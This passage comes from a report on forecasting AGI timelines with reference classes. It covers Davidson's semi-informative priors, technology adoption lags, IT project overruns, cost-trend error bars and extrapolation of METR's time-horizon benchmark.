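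Davidson checks his method against the class of technologies that researchers are trying to build now, whose outcomes are not yet known. In 2020, researchers were attempting other transformative technologies besides AGI, perhaps ten in total. If each had a high first-trial probability, the framework would predict many transformative inventions every decade. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 over ten years, and concludes that the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. If he expected fewer than 0.25, the limit would be 1/300.

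Ten technologies attempted for ten years each give a hundred chances, so half a success implies a rate of about 1 in 200 a year. A technology that began at 1 in 100 would reach that rate after a hundred years of failure, which may be why the limit is looser than simple division suggests. Davidson thinks the class is highly relevant in principle, since a method that makes absurd predictions about other technologies shouldn't be trusted on AGI, but he has very little confidence in its exact numbers.

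The class of transformative developments gives the ceiling of 1 in 130. Davidson counts two past cases and assumes that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. As a simple frequency, 1 in 130 is equivalent to two developments in about 260 years of progress at the modern pace. AGI can't be more likely in a given year than a transformative development of any kind, so 1 in 130 is an upper limit on its annual probability. If only one past development counted as transformative, the limit would be near 1 in 260, and if three did, near 1 in 87. Davidson admits that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's. Still, the class can be used to quantify the common objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic.

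Mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, used how long notable conjectures stayed open to estimate that each has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year. Conjectures resolved within months seldom become notable, so the list probably overrepresents hard ones. The estimate also describes a period before 2026, when AI systems began to resolve famous problems. Davidson trusts this class least, because he doubts that resolving a conjecture is much like developing AGI.

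| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of serious research fields | Above 1/3000; 1/300 (conservative); 1/50 (optimistic) | Above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most informative |
| Technologies now being attempted | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly informative |
| Transformative developments | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
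| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

Davidson has the best data on the class he finds least relevant and no proper data on the class he finds most relevant. He uses no formula to combine them. He favors a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, and if he had to name one number it would be 1/300, "perhaps higher".

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research group that tracks trends in AI, says that the choice of classes makes "a really big difference" to the conclusions. But in the table, the estimates within the class of research goals run from 1/3000 to 1/50, a sixtyfold range, while the single figures for the other classes lie within a factor of about three of one another. Two forecasters who both place AGI among the goals of research fields can therefore disagree more than two who choose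 different classes, if they correct differently for unrecorded failures.

The explainer also gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but that figure is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036. If he had used a first-trial probability of 4%, his estimate for 2036 would be 15%.

Reviewers proposed other classes, such as the wildest ancient ambitions, which include immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. They also suggested hard business problems, the spread of automation until machines do 90% of today's jobs, and the growth of the world economy past some milestone. Davidson did not work out what rates these classes would give.

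Another suggestion was to use the time between the first idea for a technology and its realization, as with computers (from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing) and flight (from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers). Computers took about a century. If that were typical, N would be about 100 and the chance of AGI by 2036 about 9%. Flight took more than two thousand years, which would put the chance below 1%. A forecaster using this class would still have to decide which of its members AGI resembles.

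### The start date

A forecaster who counts failures has to decide when to start counting. Davidson calls this date the regime start time, and failures before it are only weak evidence about the chance of later success. He usually uses 1956, but he also tries other dates. Around 2000, a billion dollars could first buy machines with roughly the processing power of a human brain. Another option is 1945, the date of the first digital computer, and another is around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. One could even argue for 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work.

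| Start date | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

These nested reference classes consist of years instead of inventions. The years in which brain-scale computing was affordable are a subset of the years of AI research, which are themselves among the years in which people have tried to save labor. Every year in these classes is a failure, so a broader class can only lower the forecast. The narrowest class provides so little evidence that the forecast stays close to the first-trial probability, but the broadest contains seven thousand failures, so the first-trial probability hardly matters.

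Davidson objects that a year in the Bronze Age was not the same kind of trial as a year now, because technology moved much more slowly then. He tries three ways of giving ancient years less weight than modern ones. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as 168 trials when years are weighted by world population, 220 when weighted by economic growth, and 139 when weighted by technological progress, with growth in French income per person as a proxy. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then between 2.7% and 3.1%, compared with 0.22% without weighting.

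The formula depends only on the sum of N and n, so an extra failed year has the same effect as adding one to N. A forecaster who starts in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and counts 139 failures before 1956 will make the same forecasts from then on as one who starts in 1956 with 1/239. Arguing about whether the Middle Ages count as an attempt at AGI therefore also means arguing about how hard AGI looked in 1956. Forecasters who allow for doubt about one of these questions should avoid allowing for the same doubt again in the other.

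### Years, researchers or computing power

So far each trial has been a calendar year, which groups AI with other fields by age. But AI has grown faster than most research fields, so a forecaster could instead group it with fields that have had a similar amount of work or, if computing power drives progress, measure its age in computing power.

When Davidson defines trials by research effort, each trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required. If each researcher-year counted equally, the field's rapid growth would concentrate most of the probability of AGI in about twenty years, which he finds too precise.

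He then needs a rate of ordinary growth, so that a field growing at that rate gets the same forecast as before. He uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in American research effort from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses about 11% a year, the growth in peer-reviewed papers over two decades. AI therefore gets about two and a half trials for every one in an ordinary field, so the 64 years to 2020 count as about 160 failures and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40 more chances. With N = 300, the formula gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

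The 4.3% also comes from a reference class, the whole of American research. Some individual fields have grown at around 8.6%, and if AI belongs with those fields, its growth is less exceptional and the answer is 5.1%. Estimates of AI's growth ranged from 3% to 21% a year, which gives answers from 3.2% to 11%.

The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed Davidson's work before its publication, opens his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by distinguishing ideal math papers, whose assumptions a reader can learn from the abstract and introduction, from non-ideal ones, in which "key assumptions are scattered throughout the paper". The ordinary growth rate, for example, is easy to miss because it appears well into Davidson's argument. Replacing 4.3% with 8.6% removes most of the gain from counting researchers.

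When Davidson counts computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop one AI system. He starts with the computation a dollar bought in 1956 and ends with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020, which cost about $4.6 million to train. Computing also became a hundred billion times cheaper over that period. Together, the higher spending and lower prices doubled the largest amount of computation about 59 times. By 2036 he expects computing to become another hundred times cheaper, and he considers a largest training budget of either $100 million, which would add 11 doublings, or $100 billion, which would add 21.

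To turn doublings into trials, he assumes that five doublings of computing power count as one doubling of total research effort. This ratio comes from an OpenAI analysis of an image-recognition benchmark. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computing power, while research effort doubled about once. With N = 300, the smaller budget gives a chance of about 7% by 2036 and the larger one about 12%.

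His central estimate for this unit is higher, at 15%, mostly because he gives half the weight to starting the count of failures later. On that view, a system needs at least the computation a human brain performs in two weeks, since developers would have to run an AGI for about that long to test it. Nobody passed that threshold until shortly before 2020, so the count excludes almost all the earlier failures.

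| Unit of trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central figures for calendar years and researcher-years both use a first-trial probability of 1/300 for a year of research. The 15% for computing power is the average of four calculations, only one of which uses that probability. Davidson bases the other three on estimates of the computation that a human brain performs in thirty years, or that animal nervous systems performed over evolution. Research effort and computing power give higher figures than calendar years mainly because he expected both to keep growing fast, so many more trials fall before 2036. His overall estimate, a weighted mixture of several versions of the rule, is 8%, with a range of 1% to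 18%.

Units that count inputs use more information about AI but need more assumptions. Counting years requires a first-trial probability and a start date. Counting computing power also requires forecasts of budgets and chip prices, and an exchange rate between researchers and machines. That exchange rate comes from progress on an AI benchmark, which the person in isolation was not supposed to know about. Davidson acknowledges that this breaks the rule and says he uses the result only as a light anchor.

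### Is AI research a series of trials?

Under the formula, AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year. That can't be right, because researchers build on earlier results, and in 1957 there was little to build on. Davidson addresses this objection in his reply to Hájek and Strasser and tests how much it matters in his report.

In one test, AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. The chance of AGI in the first hundred years is held fixed, so only the timing changes. The chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moves from the early decades to later ones. In another test, researchers have to complete the steps in order. After about fifty years, the yearly chance of AGI in that model is within a factor of two of the chance under the simple rule.

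These results are reassuring only to a forecaster who has no idea how many steps remain. Suppose a forecaster knew that three independent breakthroughs were still missing and that researchers had sought all of them since 1956. Even under Laplace's rule, with its generous 50% starting probability, each would have a 20% chance by 2036, and the chance of getting all three would be 0.8%. A forecaster who thought only one was missing would say 20%. The number of missing breakthroughs can therefore change the forecast by a factor of 25, but forecasters can't learn that number from a class of past inventions.

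A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, as reposted on the forum LessWrong, went further and called the framework "useless". The commenter could accept a model with a constant yearly chance of success, but thought it made no sense to speak of a clear-cut first trial, let alone give it a probability that bears on all later ones. This is a fair complaint about the name "first-trial probability". But a forecaster can choose N without considering 1956, by estimating the chance of success within a century. Davidson's 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance in a hundred years. The harder part of the complaint is that someone has to make that estimate, and the data behind it are eleven successes and an unknown number of failures.

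### The same rule at the end of 2026

If AGI as Davidson defines it has not arrived by the end of 2026, n is 70 and ten years remain until the end of 2036. With N = 300, the chance that it arrives in those ten years is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%, down from the 4.2% chance of arrival by 2036 calculated six years earlier.

| First-trial probability | By 2036, from the end of 2020 | By 2036, from the end of 2026 | By 2042, from the end of 2026 |
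|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

Nearly all of the fall comes from the shorter window. Over a new sixteen-year period, to the end of 2042, the chance is still 4.2%. The chance for the single year ahead was 1/364 at the end of 2020 and is 1/370 now, and the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving has moved from 2383 to 2395. In those six years, AI models went from writing passable paragraphs to completing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but under the rule the years count only as six failures. The person in isolation would be right to reason this way, because they have heard each year only that AGI does not exist.

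Changing the unit doesn't help. If the unit is a researcher-year, and the number of researcher-years kept growing at 11% a year, the chance by 2036 falls from 8% to 5%. If the unit is computing power, every record-breaking training run that does not produce AGI adds more failures. If a laboratory spent Davidson's whole $100 billion by 2030 and built a system just short of AGI, the rule would lower the estimated chance of AGI.

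Davidson listed this limit among the weaknesses of his framework, but in 2021 he expected the error to run in the other direction. He wrote that the "near term predictions are too high", because the best systems at the time were nowhere near AGI and the framework ignored that. He suggested ruling out the next few years by judgment. Ruling out AGI until 2025 lowered his overall estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The omitted evidence on capabilities now probably justifies an upward adjustment, but the framework offers no way to make one. He also says that the framework is less useful when people can measure progress toward a goal, as with the number of transistors on a chip. Nobody has such a measure for AGI as a whole, but METR's time horizons come close to one for software work.

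Davidson meant his numbers as a starting point to which a forecaster would add other evidence. A 2.6% chance is odds of about 1 to 37, so to bring the forecast to even odds, the evidence must be about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the evidence need only be 12 times as likely, and with 1/1000 it must be 107 times as likely.

Suppose three forecasters start with different first-trial probabilities and agree that what AI models can do at the end of 2026 is 20 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The one who started with 1/50 now puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 63%, the one who started with 1/300 at 35%, and the one who started with 1/1000 at 16%. All three first-trial probabilities fall between Davidson's floor and his optimistic estimate for a single reference class, the goals of serious research fields.

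## Technology adoption, software projects and performance trends as the class

A forecaster who thinks AI has too little in common with flight or mathematical conjectures can choose a reference class narrower than all human invention but broader than the history of one benchmark. People arguing about AI often use one of three such classes: general-purpose technologies that spread into most parts of the economy, such as electricity and the personal computer; IT projects; and technologies with yearly cost records, such as solar panels and memory chips.

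The three classes still give different forecasts. On METR's trend, the first AI model that can do a month of software work arrives in September 2027. If a laboratory plans to release such a model in December 2027, the record of IT projects suggests that it will arrive between then and the summer of 2028. If the model spreads as electricity did, it will not noticeably raise productivity until the 2060s. Much of the difference arises because the classes describe different events, which forecasters often treat as the same one.

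### How long general-purpose technologies take to spread

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. According to the economic historian Paul David, factory owners gained little from electrification until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, reorganized the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

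In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this history to forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Someone has to invent a method, someone has to build a product with it, and people then have to start using the product. They often also have to change their habits, organizations or laws to get much out of it. Each step takes time, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

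Their evidence from AI itself comes mostly from high-stakes decisions. They listed about 50 applications that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still used statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that don't show up in testing. A sepsis detection tool sold by the health software company Epic did well in the company's tests partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

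*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI is spreading as slowly as earlier technologies by counting the years from each technology's first usable product.

| Technology | First usable product | Workers using it on the job | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1977 | 25% in 1984 | 7 |
| Personal computer | 1977 | 46% in 1993 | 16 |
| Internet | 1995 | 42% in 2001 | 6 |
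| Generative AI | 2019 | 45% in mid-2026 | 7 |

By this measure, AI is about level with the internet and far ahead of the computer. Electricity probably spread even more slowly than the computer, since electric motors supplied only a tenth of factory power eight years after the first transmission line from Niagara. But matching the internet so far doesn't guarantee that AI use will keep growing, since the share of workers using the internet on the job was still 42% in 2003.

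The comparison depends on the start date, as Davidson's forecasts did. Esposito and Zhang start with the release of GPT-2 in 2019. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and finds that AI has spread faster in the United States than the computer or the internet. Anthropic (2025) similarly reports that AI reached a level of adoption in two years that the internet took about five years to reach. AI took three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to reach 45% of workers.

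Narayanan and Kapoor object that these surveys count people who barely use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. In a follow-up guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology (2025), they write that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Firms have adopted AI more slowly than workers. Esposito and Zhang cite a Census Bureau survey in which 24% of American employers used AI in October 2026, up from 17% the previous November. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives adoption rates from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

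Employment data cannot yet show whether AI is following the same lags as older technologies. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries through the first quarter of 2026. Workplaces that were open before ChatGPT lost slightly more jobs in industries with more exposure to language models, but the difference was 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be chance. In their economic model, paid hours fall by 4.6% if AI becomes 50% more efficient all at once, but by at most 0.23% if the same change takes seven years. The data rule out the sudden change, though only loosely, because the economy was also recovering from the pandemic. The data cannot distinguish the seven-year change from no effect.

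A forecaster who compares AI to electricity would also expect no visible effects at this stage, because electricity took decades to raise productivity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this argument to people who expect AI to spread quickly. But someone who expects AI never to matter much would predict the same flat statistics in 2026.

### Whether AI belongs with electricity

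*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027, argues that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures could be right, because "clinical decisions" covers much more than second opinions.

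A more important objection is that the AI Futures Project expects AI to matter mainly through its use by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, rather than by ordinary firms. A laboratory can use its own newest model without the committee approval a hospital might require, and its staff already know how to use it. If AI speeds up research inside laboratories, it could become far more capable before most firms have learned to use the previous version.

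The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that smartphones, search engines and social media, which took years to spread, are a better reference class for AI than the personal computer. It also questions the comparison with electricity, because earlier technologies helped people think and AI imitates thinking. Yet it says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how much the labor market will have changed by 2035.

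A further difficulty is that individual branches of AI could each be a general-purpose technology, as Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Forecasting AI Progress*. If so, a model that does month-long software tasks might start a new adoption timeline in 2027.

| When the 40-year clock starts | When productivity gains appear |
|---|---|
| 1956, the start of AI research | 1996 |
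| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 2062 |
| 2027, the month-long software worker | 2067 |

The first row is clearly wrong, because AI produced no large gains in 1996. Choosing between the other two requires deciding what counts as one technology. The choice of precedent matters even more. Counting from 2027, over 40% of workers would be using such models in 2033 if the lag were six years, as it was for the internet, or in 2043 if it were sixteen, as it was for the computer.

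Other forecasters think that none of these lags will apply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes their argument that a sufficiently capable AI could adapt itself to each organization and solve the problems that slow its own adoption. Factory owners had to redesign their factories, but an AI might do the equivalent work for its users. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie in regulations and institutions, and that a better model would not remove them. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

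### Delays and overruns in IT projects

The report's opening example assumed that IT schedules slip in the same proportion as budgets, but data suggest that they slip less. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, analyzed 1,355 public-sector IT projects, which on average cost $130 million and lasted 35 months. The typical project had no cost overrun and took 24% longer than expected.

Averages and typical cases hide a group of very bad projects. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that one project in six was an outlier, with an average cost overrun of 200% and an average schedule overrun of almost 70%. A release planned for a year from now would therefore take about fifteen months if it were typical and about twenty months if it were average for the worst sixth. Both are well short of the three years in the opening example.

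The costs have a much longer tail. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,392 IT projects and concluded that the overruns follow a power law. Flyvbjerg and colleagues later clarified that they had cost data for 4,677 of them. Of these, 1,870 (40%) went over budget, and 495 (11%) cost more than twice their budget.

Under a power law, the share of projects with an overrun larger than x is proportional to 1/x^α, where α measures how quickly the tail thins out. The blogger Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, summarizes research that found an α of 0.92 for IT projects, with 18% running more than 50% over budget. Each time x doubles, the share then falls to 53% of what it was. If the law holds from 50% upward, the shares are:

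| Cost overrun of more than | Share of IT projects |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 9.5% |
| 200% | 5.0% |
| 400% | 2.7% |

The second row is close to the 11% that Flyvbjerg and colleagues counted. Percival's figures are second-hand, but if α is below 1, the distribution has no finite average. The average of a sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows, because sooner or later it includes a project so expensive that it outweighs many of the others. In that case, a planner can't budget for the average overrun but can still use a percentile, as the reviewers of the Edinburgh tram did when they chose a budget with an 80% chance of being enough.

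The class also can't produce a date by itself, because it supplies only a multiplier to apply to someone's planned schedule. If one person expects AGI in 5 years and another expects it in 30, adding 24% to both gives about 6 and 37 years, so the gap between them grows from 25 years to 31. The multiplier is useful when a team has a specification, a budget and a deadline, such as a hospital installing an AI system for scheduling operations, but nobody has a plan of that kind for AGI.

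### Error bars from 53 technologies

In 1965, Gordon Moore noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was growing exponentially. In the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, while in Wright's law it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested these laws on the cost records of many technologies. Their abstract, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), reports that Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was close behind. They also found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% for each year further ahead, so the error grows faster than the length of the forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law overpredicts, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. For these technologies,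 then, forecasts based on years differ little from those based on production. By contrast, Davidson's central estimate almost quadrupled when he replaced calendar years with computing power.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a similar data set to work out how large forecast errors should be. From 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources, household appliances and food, they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Costs fell by about 57% a year for DNA sequencing and 39% for transistors, but only about 2% for milk.

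The rates differ so much that their average would be a poor forecast for almost any member of the class. Farmer and Lafond therefore take each technology's rate from its own history and use the whole class to learn how wrong such forecasts usually are.

In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year raises the expected cost in every later year. Let K be the typical size of a shock, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the rate, and τ the number of years ahead. If the shocks are independent and the record is long, the expected squared error of the forecast is approximately

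K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ in the parentheses comes from shocks between now and the forecast date. The τ²/m comes from estimating the rate from a limited record, and it matters most for long forecasts from short histories. With m = 5, the two terms are equal for a forecast five years ahead, but τ²/m is four times as large as τ for a forecast twenty years ahead.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond went back to each year in each technology's record, estimated the rate from the previous five changes, and forecast the costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew with time in the way the formula predicted, but they were about twice as large. The researchers attributed this to shocks that tend to persist, so that an unusually good year often follows another. They added a parameter for this persistence, θ, and chose 0.63 for all 53 technologies because it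 best matched the errors. The expected squared error is then

K² × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²).

Their example is the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. The logarithm of the price had fallen by 0.10 a year over 33 yearly changes, with a K of 0.15. The forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, goes as follows:

1. The trend lowers the logarithm by 17 × 0.10 = 1.7, which gives a price of about $0.15.
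2. The term τ + τ²/m is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8.
3. Allowing for persistent shocks raises this to 47.4.
4. Multiplying by K² = 0.0225 gives an expected squared error of 1.07, so the typical error is 1.03.

An error of 1.03 in the logarithm means the price could easily be 2.8 times higher or lower than the forecast. The price has about a two-thirds chance of being between $0.05 and $0.42, and a 95% chance of being between $0.02 and $1.18. There is about a 5% chance that the price does not fall at all, which would require progress to be 1.65 typical errors slower than the trend.

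With independent shocks, the chance would be only 1.3%. The difference comes from θ, the only value this forecast takes from the other technologies. Farmer and Lafond use a single θ for the whole class because each technology's record is too short to estimate its own reliably.

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They knew which technologies had improved because they had the complete records, but someone forecasting partway through would not have known. They report that removing data made little difference to their results. Still, their error bars describe only technologies that turned out to improve, much as Davidson's list of ambitious goals contains only successes. They also found some evidence that progress more than eleven years ahead tended to be slower than forecast.

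AI would be an extreme member of this class. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 2.3 a year on the same logarithmic scale, compared with 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster technologies had larger shocks, about three quarters as large as their yearly improvement. This pattern suggests wide error bars for a fast AI trend, but how wide is a guess, because none of the 53 improved nearly that fast.

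### Matching the class to the milestone

| Class | Past cases | What it supplies | Milestone it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Electricity, computers and the internet | A lag between a usable product and its effects | Economic impact |
| IT projects | Thousands of projects | A multiplier for a planned date or budget | Delivery of a planned system |
| Technologies with cost records | 53 improving technologies | Error bars for an existing trend | A measured cost or capability |

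Edison's generators already worked in 1882, and electricity's 40-year lag was between having electricity and getting much out of it. Using that lag to argue that AI will not manage month-long software tasks for decades is therefore a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid it and say that their view does not depend on AI progress slowing down. When some readers warmed to their essay after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, they replied in the guide that neither one model's release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the essay.

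The opposite mistake is to treat a capability trend as a forecast of economic impact. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% of bar exam takers, but the exam tests knowledge much more than it tests the work lawyers do. They also discuss a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", defined by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95% chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is weak evidence about whether AI will replace professional workers.

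Extrapolating a trend works best when the milestone is a value of the quantity being measured. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who in 1995 plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. They correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Most other AI forecasts did badly, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this may be because those forecasts were about general machine intelligence, which has no agreed measure. Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) had proposed applying the methods of Nagy and colleagues to AI, but warned that it is hard to choose the right measure of progress.

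Choosing a measure of progress can be difficult even for ordinary products. Farmer and Lafond's data include television sets, which improved greatly in quality while their prices fell, so price alone understates the progress. An AI benchmark can overstate progress if models improve faster at the test than at the work it is supposed to represent.

IT projects are a poor guide to AI capabilities because their record of delays contains no information about how likely a project is to finish on time but perform worse than expected. A laboratory could complete a training run on schedule and within budget, then find that the model manages week-long tasks instead of month-long ones.

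When a milestone depends on several of these steps, a forecaster can use a different reference class for each. Suppose AI models can do month-long software tasks in September 2027, as METR's trend suggests. A company that then plans a one-year project to install such a model would typically finish in about fifteen months, around the end of 2028. If workers adopt these models at a rate between those of the internet and the computer, over 40% of workers would be using them sometime between 2033 and 2043. Most of the uncertainty comes from the adoption step, which has only three precedents.

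This sequence assumes that adoption follows capabilities, which may not be true inside AI laboratories. According to *AI is not normal technology*, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code. If tools like this speed up AI research, adoption by a few laboratories could make the capability trend steeper long before most companies have finished adopting AI. Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes a constant underlying rate, but they point out that computers have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less.

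## One benchmark's own history as the class

A forecaster who extends METR's time-horizon series doesn't have to decide whether AI is more like electricity or an IT project. They still have to choose which period of the series to extend and judge whether its tests resemble the milestone they are forecasting.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave the same 170 tasks to AI models and to professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files was a shell script, took people three seconds. One of the longer tasks, making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, took eight hours. Kwa and colleagues took each task's length to be the geometric mean of the times people needed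 when they succeeded. For 21 tasks without recorded times from successful attempts, they estimated the length themselves.

Each model then tried each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for the chance p that it completes a task that takes people a time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%, and a fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86. If that value still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon should already complete about 17% of month-long tasks. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the length of the tasks METR had when it published the method.

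GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, reached 110 minutes. The fitted horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because a suite with tasks that are unusually easy for AI would raise every model's horizon together and leave the slope the same.

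### The choice of window

The September 2027 date for month-long software tasks is based on the 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues. With the older doubling time of 207 days, the 2.6 doublings from 27 to 167 hours take about 18 months instead of 9.5, which moves the date to May 2028.

The two rates describe different periods, and other rates are available. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for models released since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024, on both the original 170 tasks and a revised set of 228. The dates below come from applying each doubling time to a 27-hour horizon in November 2026.

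| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Month-long tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | April 2028 | 196 days | April 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | January 2028 | 131 days | October 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | September 2027 | 89 days | July 2027 |

The windows are nested reference classes within one series. A shorter window describes current progress better if the rate has changed, but it contains fewer models. If models appear at a steady pace and their horizons scatter independently around the trend, halving the window makes the error in the estimated slope about 2.8 times as large, because there are half as many points and they cover half as much time. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it rested on only seven frontier models.

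The choice of doubling time matters more for distant milestones, because any error in it is repeated with each remaining doubling. For tasks of 167 hours, about a working month, doubling times of 3.6 months and 207 days give dates eight months apart. For a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings away, they give October 2028 and May 2030. In 2025, when month-long tasks were more than six doublings away, extrapolating from Kwa and colleagues' long window gave mid-2029 for those tasks, and extrapolating from their short window gave about 2027.

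One way to choose a window is to hide part of the data and see which curve predicts it best. Epoch AI did this for four measures of AI capability. Three of them, including METR's horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This supports a window that starts around 2024, when such models appeared, but it doesn't settle how short the window should be. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) got a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 alone, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 for the whole history. He still thought progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than before.

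### When the tasks change

The two task sets in the table give different doubling times for the same periods. For its revised set, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend became steeper even though the models had not changed.

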